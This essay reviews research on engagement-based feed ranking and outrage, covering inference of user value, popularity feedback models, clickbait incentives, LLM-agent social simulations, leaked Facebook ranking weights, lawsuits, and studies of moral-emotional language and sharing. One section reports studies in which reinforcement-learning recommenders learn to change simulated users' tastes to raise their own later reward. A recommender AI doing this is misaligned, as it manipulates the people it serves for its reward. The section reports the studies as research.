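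Milli and colleagues use a method from the social sciences, where researchers infer things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or quality of life, from things they can. The method needs at least one action whose meaning is known, called an anchor. The paper uses the "See less often" button and assumes that nobody taps it on a tweet they value. Suppose people tap it on 2% of the tweets they do not value and on 0.5% of the tweets whose links they followed. Then they did not value a quarter (0.5 ÷ 2) of the tweets whose links they followed, so following a link implies a 75% chance that the user valued the tweet.

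The real calculation also has to account for the order in which people act. Users often open a tweet to see what it is before they dismiss it, so opened tweets get more taps on the button. When Milli and colleagues ignored this, opening a tweet looked like evidence that the user didn't value it. After they corrected for it, every action except opting out of notifications counted as evidence that the user valued the tweet.

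They applied the method to tweets that Twitter had recommended through notifications, starting from an assumed 50% chance that the user valued the tweet. A click was weak evidence of value, raising the chance to only 65%. The chance rose to 77% if the user watched a video, 80% if they stayed for more than 6 seconds, 84% if they followed a link, 93% if they replied and 95% if they stayed for more than 12 seconds. Likes and reposts were also stronger evidence than replies.

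Combinations of actions matter too. If a user opened a notification from her phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the chance that she valued the tweet was 91%. If she clicked on the notification while already in the app and then stayed a long time, the chance was only 64%, because she might have stayed anyway. A ranking score that adds a fixed amount for each action cannot capture this difference.

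The figure for replies is questionable. Milli and colleagues note that people might reply to a post out of anger, without valuing it. But someone who writes a furious reply may never think of tapping "See less often", and the method then counts the reply as a sign of value. A different anchor, such as likes, would have its own problems, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely.

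Milli and colleagues also assumed that notifications sent at random had no value, and that half of those the algorithm chose did. They checked that the results were consistent with one another but did not compare them with users' survey answers, which they list as a further test. Even so, likes scored at least as high as replies, so there is no obvious reason to count one reply as much as 27 likes, as Twitter did in 2023.

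### Feedback through popularity

On a real platform, a user's likes and shares also help determine what other people see. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) model a platform that ranks news articles by popularity. Each user and each article has a position on a line from left to right. Most users are more likely to click on articles from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on articles near the top of the list. After reading an article, a user may like or share it, but only if it is close to her own position.

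The crucial assumption is that people with extreme views like and share more. In the simplest version of the formula, someone half a standard deviation from the centre has a 12% chance of being the type who likes and shares at all, compared with 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η, which the platform chooses. Suppose readers like or share a moderate article after 5% of clicks and an extreme one after 30%. If η is 0, the two gain equally from each click. If η is 100, the moderate article gains an average of 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6 points per click and the extreme one gains 1 + 100 × 0.30 = 31. The extreme article then moves up the list, where more people click on it, including moderates who would not have looked for it.

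In simulations by Germano and colleagues, raising η from 0 to 100 increased polarization from 1.8 to 2.8 on an index based on the gap between what the left and the right click on. Misinformation, which they define as the average distance of clicked articles from the truth, rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Total engagement also rose, so a company that cares only about engagement would choose a high η. Separate rankings for left and right increased polarization further but had no effect on misinformation.

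Even if everyone stands by every like they give, the most active users can still shape the feed that moderates see. This problem is therefore different from the conflict between two selves, and better self-control would not solve it.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first, used in the main analysis, is that the truth lies at the midpoint between the two camps, which makes an extreme article inaccurate by definition. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change if the truth lies far to one side. The second is that people with extreme views are more likely to like and share articles. When they made people at all positions equally likely to do so, raising η still increased engagement but reduced both polarization and misinformation. They defend the second assumption with data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, which show political sharing concentrated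 at the two extremes and no such pattern for sport or entertainment.

#### Two laboratory tests

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, tested a version of the model on people. They first checked the model's assumptions about behaviour. They recruited 432 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed them lists of ten articles about the same event in random order. The events concerned gender policies, vaccination, immigration or climate change, and each article had a left, centre or right label. Participants clicked on one article and then said whether they would like or share it on social media.

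The results supported all the assumptions. Each step up the list made a click about 9% more likely, so participants were about twice as likely to click an article in first place as the same article in tenth. People with extreme views chose articles matching their position about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and people in the centre did so about twice as often. After clicking, about 50% of participants on the far left and 47% on the far right said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

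In the second experiment, 1,534 participants used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. A neutral version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same order. An engagement version ranked the lists separately for left, centre and right participants, and a like or share added 100 points to the one point for a click. D'Ignazi and colleagues ran each version three times on each of the four topics, which made 24 lists with about 253 clicks each.

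Under the engagement version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist articles. Clicks by participants in the centre did not change significantly. The rankings had moved in the same direction. For right-leaning participants, far-right articles moved up from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2, and centrist articles moved down from 2.4 to 5.5.

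The experiment shows that the feedback loop can work on real people, but under strong conditions. A like counted for 100 times as much as a click, and every participant had to choose one of ten articles, all political. The two versions differed in both personalisation and the reward for likes, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two factors. In the team's simulations, personalisation had the larger effect.

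Clicks on the same list also influence one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of clicks. The results held when D'Ignazi and colleagues grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but counting each whole list as one observation left too few observations for a significance test. They measured which articles people clicked on, but not changes in opinion or how angry the articles were.

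### What authors learn to write

Germano and colleagues keep the supply of articles fixed, but writers can see what does well and produce more of it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) analyses a contest between writers who can put effort into improving their content and into clickbait, which takes less effort and makes the content more engaging without improving it. In one case with two writers, engagement is the sum of both kinds of effort. If the platform could rank posts only by the effort put into improving them, neither writer would put any into clickbait. Ranking by engagement rewards clickbait too, because engagement counts the same whichever kind of effort produced it.

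Suppose one reporter spends a day checking a hospital's pay figures, and another spends a minute adding the word "disgusting" to a headline. If each change attracts 500 extra replies, a ranking based on replies rewards both equally, but the second reporter can repeat hers many times a day. Writers who depend on reach then have a reason to copy her, and their angrier headlines also appear in feeds that show the newest posts first. How widely this spreads depends on how many writers are competing for attention, since someone who posts holiday photographs for her family has little reason to do the same.

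### Changing tastes instead of serving them

In all the models above, users' tastes stay the same. If what people watch today affects what they want tomorrow, a ranking system might increase engagement by changing their tastes. Suppose a man watches 5 minutes of gardening videos a day if an app offers them, but only 3 minutes of political rants. After ten days of rants, though, he acquires a taste for them and watches 12 minutes a day. A system that maximises today's viewing will show him gardening every day, for a total of 300 minutes over 60 days. A system that maximises the 60-day total will show him rants. He will watch 20 minutes less over the first ten days than he would have with gardening, but his total will be 630 minutes, with 30 in the first ten days and 600 in the remaining 50.

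A system that serves existing tastes might also have shown this man more political videos, but only after he had shown an interest in them. The long-sighted system shows him videos that he currently likes less, because watching them will change his tastes. The company's log would look much the same in both cases, with a growing interest in politics followed by more political videos. A change of taste is not always bad, since people are often grateful to the friend who made them sit through their first opera.

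Whether a system pursues such a strategy depends on how it learns. Krueger and colleagues distinguish revealed incentives from hidden ones in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's results. It is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and otherwise it is hidden. In the gardening example the incentive is always present, but a system that learns only from the next response cannot discover it. Even when an incentive is revealed, a system may not learn the behaviour, for instance because the effects on users are too hard to predict.

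Recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise reward over a series of decisions, can have an incentive to change users' preferences. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) demonstrated this with a simple media recommender built around Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward from each possible choice. The recommender learned to shift simulated users' preferences because doing so increased its later reward.

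In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues looked for a way to detect and discourage such shifts. They scored recommendations against three sets of tastes: those that simulated users ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. In one comparison, an ordinary system scored 7.49 by users' final tastes, but −0.08 by their original tastes and −1.09 by their tastes under random recommendations. A system with a penalty for shifting tastes scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, giving up some engagement but producing recommendations that users would have liked by all three standards.

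These results come from simple test environments and simulated users whose tastes could be influenced. They show that a recommender could learn to change users' tastes to increase its reward, but not that any deployed feed does so. X's published formula and TikTok's simplified one both add up predicted responses to a single post or video, with no term for what the user will want later. This suggests that their ranking models optimise only for immediate responses, so they should not learn to change tastes to increase later reward.

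The choice of weights could bring the incentive back. If a company tests different weights for several months and keeps those that increase visits, it will favour any that happen to change users' tastes in a profitable direction, even though no part of the software plans ahead. Outside researchers would find this difficult to detect, because they would have to measure users' tastes somewhere other than the feed.

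### Division without engagement ranking

According to the theories so far, the problem is that rankings reward engagement. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) offer the best counterexample, a simulated platform where political division persists after they remove engagement ranking. They created 500 users, each played by a language model (mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) with a persona based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from other accounts.

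In the basic version, the posts from other accounts were mostly ones that had attracted many reposts. About 92% of follower links were between members of the same party, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

Larooij and Törnberg describe these as the results of a platform without complex recommendation algorithms. But half of each basic feed favoured popular posts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The evidence that ranking is not to blame therefore comes from a second version, which showed posts from other accounts newest first. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user averaged 56 followers instead of 203. But users followed their own side just as heavily, and the link between partisanship and influence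 grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in an unfiltered feed.

On this account, division comes from reposting and following. Users discover a new author through a repost, follow that author if the author seems to be on their side, and their feeds fill up with the author's posts and reposts. This loop doesn't depend on ranking, so it would continue in a newest-first feed. Showing users more posts from the other party made little difference, because they kept engaging with their own side.

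Popularity ranking made attention far more concentrated in the simulation, and a real ranked feed might also change whom people follow, so the simulation does not show that ranking is harmless. Larooij and Törnberg measured who follows whom and who gets attention, so a feed could become much angrier without changing their results. Their simulated users also cannot lose sleep and have no impulsive self that keeps them scrolling late at night, so a simulation of this kind can test a theory about networks but not whether people endorse their feeds.

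Language models may also behave differently from the people they simulate. A model given a "Republican" persona may act out a stereotype and follow fellow Republicans more consistently than a real voter would. Larooij and Törnberg found the same broad patterns with two other language models, but all three may have learned similar stereotypes from similar text.

Comparing simulations with real people is a better check. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), researchers from institutions including Meta and the University of Warsaw simulated 13,835 users who reacted to real posts from X. They tested three ways of getting users to engage with verified news, and compared the effect of one, adding more news to the feed, with results from a study of human participants. The two effects had the same direction and were similar in size relative to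 the amount of news added. This is encouraging for simulations of short-term engagement with news, but it does not validate simulations of how friendships, parties or opinions develop over thousands of steps.

### Assumptions that need data

Each theory's prediction changes if one of its assumptions changes. For example, rewarding likes and shares moves a feed towards the extremes if people with extreme views are the most active, but towards the centre if everyone is equally active. Evidence about extreme views is not enough to show whether ranking promotes outrage, because people can express extreme views calmly or moderate views angrily. Researchers have to measure whether angry posts attract more of the actions that a ranking rewards, and whether those posts then appear more often in ranked feeds than in a specified alternative.

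Endorsement depends mainly on how much of their use people would give up on reflection, and on whether outrage makes up an unusually large share of what they would give up. If people would still choose to read the angry posts, the case against showing those posts has to be based on harm to other people or to politics.

Testing the theories about authors and tastes requires evidence over longer periods, because users may take months to develop a taste for political rants, and authors may take months to adapt to a new ranking.

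## What the companies' own records show

A platform can directly test what the theories assume. It knows which posts draw angry replies, and it can remove one term from the ranking score for a random share of users and see how their feeds change. The public knows most about such work at Facebook, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, leaked more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, indexes those that the news site Gizmodo has published.

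The documents are not a fair sample of Facebook's research. Haugen had worked on its Civic Integrity team, and integrity staff looked for harm, so the collection probably overrepresents research that found problems. Gizmodo also withheld two parts of a series explaining the metric at the centre of the story. Much of the rest is public only through newspaper articles, which often give a finding without its method or sample size.

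In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders and staff. He wrote that researchers propose many fixes, some of which would do more harm than good, so declining to adopt one is not the same as ignoring the research. He added that no single study is conclusive and that it would be more worrying if Facebook did no such research. In the post, he did not dispute the ranking figures that the Journal had printed.

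### Why Facebook changed its ranking in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour posts likely to produce "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018) that the aim was for users to connect more with people and consume less media in isolation. He said the software would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and place them higher. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research finding that passive viewing is worse for well-being than interacting with people, and told users he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. At the end of the month Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had already cut that time by roughly 5%.

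The company's second, less public motive was a fear among staff that users might eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Wall Street Journal article that Clegg was partly answering, report that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017 and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. One employee gave both motives in a training video, citing an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and the likelihood that people would abandon an app that was bad for them.

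In an autumn 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook maintained that research on well-being had heavily driven the change. The company could have wanted both to improve well-being and to keep people posting. These aims can still require different weights, since a comment that keeps people posting may not benefit its writer or its reader.

### What a like, a comment and a reshare were worth

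Facebook chose its weights in little more than a month, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (CNN Business). The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
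|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give the same scale except for events, where they list 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP.

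Before any adjustment for closeness, a photograph of a puppy with 60 likes, 4 "love" reactions and 2 significant comments would earn 60 + 20 + 60 = 140 points. A post that starts a quarrel about parking, with 10 likes, 6 "angry" reactions and 12 significant comments, would earn 10 + 30 + 360 = 400. The parking post would score nearly three times as many points as the photograph, despite getting fewer than half as many responses.

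Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a non-profit research organisation, told Metz that the research looked limited because the document mentioned no questions about what posts or comments contained. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but the company still gave a reshare with a few words attached the full 30 points. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the metric was based on substantial research, that the company had tested it three times before launch, and that likes, comments and shares had already counted in the ranking.

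By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined. According to a November 2019 research note cited by Metz, the metric raised daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed. The two accounts conflict on whether time spent rose or fell, perhaps because they cover different periods. The gains also varied by country. In India the metric reduced the number of daily Android users, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that it no longer increased visits.

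Users were less satisfied than those figures suggest. Facebook surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen. Critics describe this same gap between engagement and stated preference. However, the published account gives neither the share who felt this way nor a comparison group, so the new ranking may not have caused all of the decline. Users' dissatisfaction also doesn't mean they wanted a newest-first feed. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote slides from May 2018 in which an employee describes nearly universal evidence that people prefer ranked feeds and that usage drops at once when ranking is off. The same employee thought ranking had made friendships shallower, because users can accept near-strangers as friends if the software will hide their dull posts.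 Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's articles on self-care and animals struggled. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

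In a November 2018 memo, Facebook's researchers reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts carrying them had more negative comments, and that the pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. Metz does not describe an experiment, and widely seen posts tend to collect more clicks and more negative comments, so the result alone does not show that anger caused the clicks. A publisher looking at its own numbers might still conclude that it did. The memo's author predicted that some publishers would do the right thing and others would choose profit "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

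In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on interviews with European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of a change to Facebook's algorithm. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021), which carried the Washington Post's account. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. Some parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

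This is rare evidence about how authors adapt to a ranking, which short A/B tests cannot detect. But it rests on the parties' own accounts, and a politician has reason to blame Facebook for an ugly campaign. Other events also make the ranking's effect hard to isolate. Hagey and Horwitz cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but the period measured began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking.

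An outside study by Kevin Reuning and colleagues had similar trouble isolating the cause. It found that by the first half of 2019, shares of local Republican parties' posts in the United States had doubled relative to shares of local Democratic parties' posts, although the Democrats posted more often. In Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, Reuning said that the timing fitted the ranking change but that nobody could establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

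In reply, Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation and that the integrity team exists to find and limit the damage. In the memo to staff, Facebook argued that polarization had been rising in the United States for decades before social media and had fallen in several countries where social media use is high. If Facebook were the chief cause, the company reasoned, polarization would rise wherever Facebook is popular. It added that divisive posts also circulate on messaging apps that have no ranking, that one platform's ranking cannot explain a whole society's divisions, and that Facebook does not profit from polarization.

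The international comparison is a good argument against treating Facebook as the main cause of polarization, but it does not address the narrower complaint that the ranking rewarded attacks and that parties therefore wrote more of them. The memo partly conceded that point, acknowledging that the change made users more likely to see posts by a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views.

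### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016 and from 2017 counted each as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), reports that Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to tap the angry face to signal dislike. Doing so would have shown that user more posts like the one they disliked, because the software counted the angry reaction as interest.

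In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of all reactions to four times that of a like. The next year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine content. Staff proposed giving anger a lower weight than other reactions, but the company twice left the weights unchanged. Some employees defended anger as a core human emotion or pointed to its role in protests against corrupt regimes. In 2020, after further research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes and then, in September, cut anger to zero. Presentation also played a part, as staff working on a July 2020 proposal quoted by Metz had asked the communications staff whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

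Data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. If that is right, the old weight had been causing harm without increasing engagement. But Merrill and Oremus do not report the size of these effects, and Facebook was adjusting other weights at about the same time, including those for "love", "sad" and single-character comments.

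The weight on anger may also have mattered less than the attention it received suggests. Users tapped the angry face 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those taps would have added about 2.1 billion points, a thirtieth of the total from likes. In the parking quarrel above, setting the weight on anger to zero lowers the score only from 400 to 370, because nearly all of the points come from comments. The effect would be larger on posts that draw a high share of angry reactions. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Post's framing, arguing that engineers had to give the new reactions some weight and that the article had buried important information.

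Comments and other boosts also weakened Facebook's attempts to push bad posts down. One method was to halve a suspect post's score. This usually worked because most posts scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

### Predicted sharing further down the chain

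One part of the 2018 ranking, "downstream MSI", raised a post if the software predicted that people would share it or comment on it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rank high in the feed of someone who had little interest in it. For example, a user who would never comment on her cousin's post about a miracle cure might see it near the top because the software predicted that her friends would argue about it if she shared it.

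Facebook's researchers had found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Early tests showed that lowering the downstream term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those categories in spring 2020. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Clegg's point about trade-offs applies here, since sharing also spreads useful posts, but the trade-off Zuckerberg named was with the engagement metric.

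An undated internal note, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a planned test of the wider change in most of the countries that Facebook considered at highest risk of violence, excluding the United States. For a month, 3% of users would be split among three versions of the feed, with another 1% as a control group. One version would slow posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, another would demote posts that had been reshared at least twice, and the third would remove the downstream term for all content. The team wanted to include all content because its software failed to recognise many civic posts in those countries. It planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation as well as MSI and visits. The experiment was well designed and no outsider could have run it, but the note gives no results. In a comment below the note, an employee reported that demoting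 deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, but gave no figure.

Facebook later moved toward what Stepanov had proposed. In August 2021 it announced wider tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the company had decided that the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes many further changes that lowered the priority of news and political content, so the 2018 weights do not show how the feed works now.

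### Disclosures in court

American lawsuits over harm to young users have since made more internal records public. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Google's YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, blamed her use of Instagram and YouTube from a young age for depression and other problems. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

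Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June, the judge refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Meta filed notice of appeal in July and Google said it would appeal too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In a separate case, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta over harm to children, which Meta also said it would appeal.

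The Los Angeles verdict provides little evidence about ranking. American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay and the endless feed. The jury decided whether negligent design had harmed her, without having to decide whether engagement ranking promotes outrage.

Some of the records show more directly whether people endorse their own use. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes an internal memo reporting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. Bing's researchers recommended measuring return visits as a safeguard against optimising for short-term engagement. But in Instagram's own research, which Haugen leaked in 2021, teenagers said they wished they could spend less time on the app but could not stop, which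 the researchers called "an addict's narrative".

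## Which posts attract engagement

In Facebook's leaked records, a publisher and several political parties complained that attacks did best on the platform. They had reasons to blame the ranking, but outside researchers can check the complaint against public posts. Researchers usually collect a large number of posts, score the wording of each, and see which wording goes with more shares.

### Moral and emotional words

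In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They called a word "moral-emotional" if it appeared on both an existing list of moral words and an existing list of emotional words, as "hate" does. They estimated how the number of retweets changed with each extra moral-emotional word, after adjusting for factors such as the author's follower count and whether the tweet contained a link or a picture.

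Each moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% more for same-sex marriage and 24% more for climate change. The average across topics was 20% more (a ratio of 1.20). The increase compounds with each word, so a tweet that would otherwise get 10 retweets would get an estimated 12 with one such word and 14.4 with two. Words that were moral but not emotional made little or no difference.

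The moral-emotional words counted in this study include positive ones such as "compassion", so its results are not only about outrage, although people often cite it as evidence that outrage spreads. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer, at a time when most tweets on the subject were celebratory. In tweets about climate change, only the negative words were associated with more retweets. Anger was associated with more sharing of tweets about climate change and less sharing of tweets about same-sex marriage. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words were associated with a larger increase in retweets among people on the tweeter's own side than among opponents.

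### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, first reproduced these results from the original data, then applied the method to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them, tweets about COVID-19 and tweets about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election. In tweets about the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, they predicted 9% less sharing. The other three, much smaller collections showed no clear effect. Burton and colleagues could add the original study's adjustments only for the COVID-19 and Mueller tweets, and when they did, the COVID-19 effect disappeared.

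Burton and colleagues then tried a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet. Each additional X, Y or Z went with 8% more sharing in the COVID-19 tweets, 13% in the #MeToo tweets and 12% in the Mueller tweets. The letter count predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and it fitted the data better than the count of moral-emotional words in five. Longer tweets contain more of every letter, which might explain part of this. But the typical estimate for the letters stayed positive across dozens of versions of the analysis, some of which adjusted for length. For moral-emotional words, the association with sharing in the same collection could be positive, negative or absent, depending on the adjustments and on how many of the most popular tweets were left out.

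Burton and colleagues argue that almost anything can correlate with sharing in huge, messy data sets, so a statistically significant correlation is weak evidence of a cause. They do not claim that moral language has no effect, and they note that laboratory work seems to support one.

The original researchers responded with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They repeated the 2017 study on 849,266 posts, using a preregistered analysis plan, and found a ratio of 1.15. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations, and found a ratio of 1.12. FORRT's replication database entry, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, gives the combined ratio as 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.20.

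This is a good answer to the objection that the result does not generalise, but a much weaker answer to the letters X, Y and Z. If some unmeasured feature of tweets produces the correlation, it can do so in all 27 studies, and combining them only makes the misleading estimate more precise.

Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, replaced the word lists with a language model that classifies each post as a whole. Tested against human coders, the model correctly sorted 72% of tweets as moral or non-moral, compared with 68–70% for the word lists. They then applied it to the nine collections from both sides of the dispute. In these early results, moral content predicted more retweets in seven of the nine, with ratios as high as 3.73. They describe the effects as far larger than those from word lists, but the comparison is unsound because,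 for gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, they used the 2017 figures for purely moral words (0.98, 0.99 and 1.04) instead of those for moral-emotional words.

Topic may explain some of the disagreement. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely in controversies about individuals' conduct, but that the effect weakened or even reversed in controversies about how institutions govern. Ordinary users also gained more from emotional language than verified and institutional accounts. Overall, the evidence supports a modest average association between moral-emotional words and sharing, perhaps 12–15% per word, that varies a great deal between topics.

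### Posts about the other party

References to political opponents predict sharing more strongly than moral-emotional words do. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, collected 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted references to each political side, including politicians' names and labels such as "far-right". On average, each reference to the other side was associated with 67% higher odds of a share or retweet. The increase was 29–57% for news outlets and 58–180% for members of Congress. Moral-emotional words were associated with an increase of 5–17%. References to the author's own side had no consistent effect, ranging from 25% less sharing to 37% more.

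A post can mention the other side without being hostile. One of the most popular posts from a liberal outlet, with 82,886 shares, announced Donald Trump's impeachment. The names of presidents and party leaders appear in important news, which people would share even if it expressed no hostility.

The emoji reactions on Facebook are better evidence of animosity. For liberal outlets, each reference to the other side was associated with 3.3 times as many angry reactions and 2.9 times as many laughing ones. For conservative outlets the figures were 1.8 and 2.5, so mockery may have mattered more than anger for them. References to the outlet's own side were associated with more "love" reactions. These are all professional accounts with partisan audiences, and the same words might attract less engagement for someone posting to relatives.

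### Randomised headlines

Upworthy, a website that helped to pioneer clickbait, often wrote several headlines for one story and showed each to a random group of visitors. Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed these tests, which covered about 105,000 versions of headlines, 370 million showings and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word made visitors 2.3% more likely to click.

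The effect is small, but the evidence for it is stronger than any from retweet counts. Upworthy randomly assigned readers to different headlines for the same story, so neither the subject nor the audience can explain the difference. It also knew how many people had seen each headline. The negative headlines may still have differed in ways besides their negative words, since editors wrote them and did not swap single words at random.

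Negative words also cover much more than outrage. In the Upworthy tests, sad words attracted clicks, while angry words made no clear difference. In the 2017 study of Twitter by Brady and colleagues, sadness was associated with 27% fewer retweets. People may read sad stories that they wouldn't share with friends. If so, a feed trained on clicks would treat those stories differently from one trained on shares.

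### Outrage and false news

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024) measured outrage and sharing, using data from more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, and two experiments with 1,475 participants. Links to sources known for misinformation provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy sources. Posts that provoked more outrage also tended to be shared more, and this correlation was at least as strong for misinformation as for trustworthy news. People were also more willing to share misinformation without reading it first if it provoked outrage.

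Outrage also helps accurate reporting spread, so a ranking that demoted every post that makes people angry would demote true stories about corrupt officials or dangerous hospitals too. But a ranking that rewards shares helps the publisher of an invented scandal about as much as the publisher of a real one.

*Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* found that, among about 4,100 users, those with more exposure to false claims by political elites also expressed more outrage in their own tweets. This correlation does not show whether exposure made users angrier or whether angry people choose to follow such politicians.

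### How people may learn to express outrage

People can see how many likes and shares their posts get. Suppose a man complains mildly about a late bus and gets 2 likes, then calls the bus company's managers crooks and gets 40. He has learned that his followers reward angrier posts, even if he doesn't decide to become angrier.

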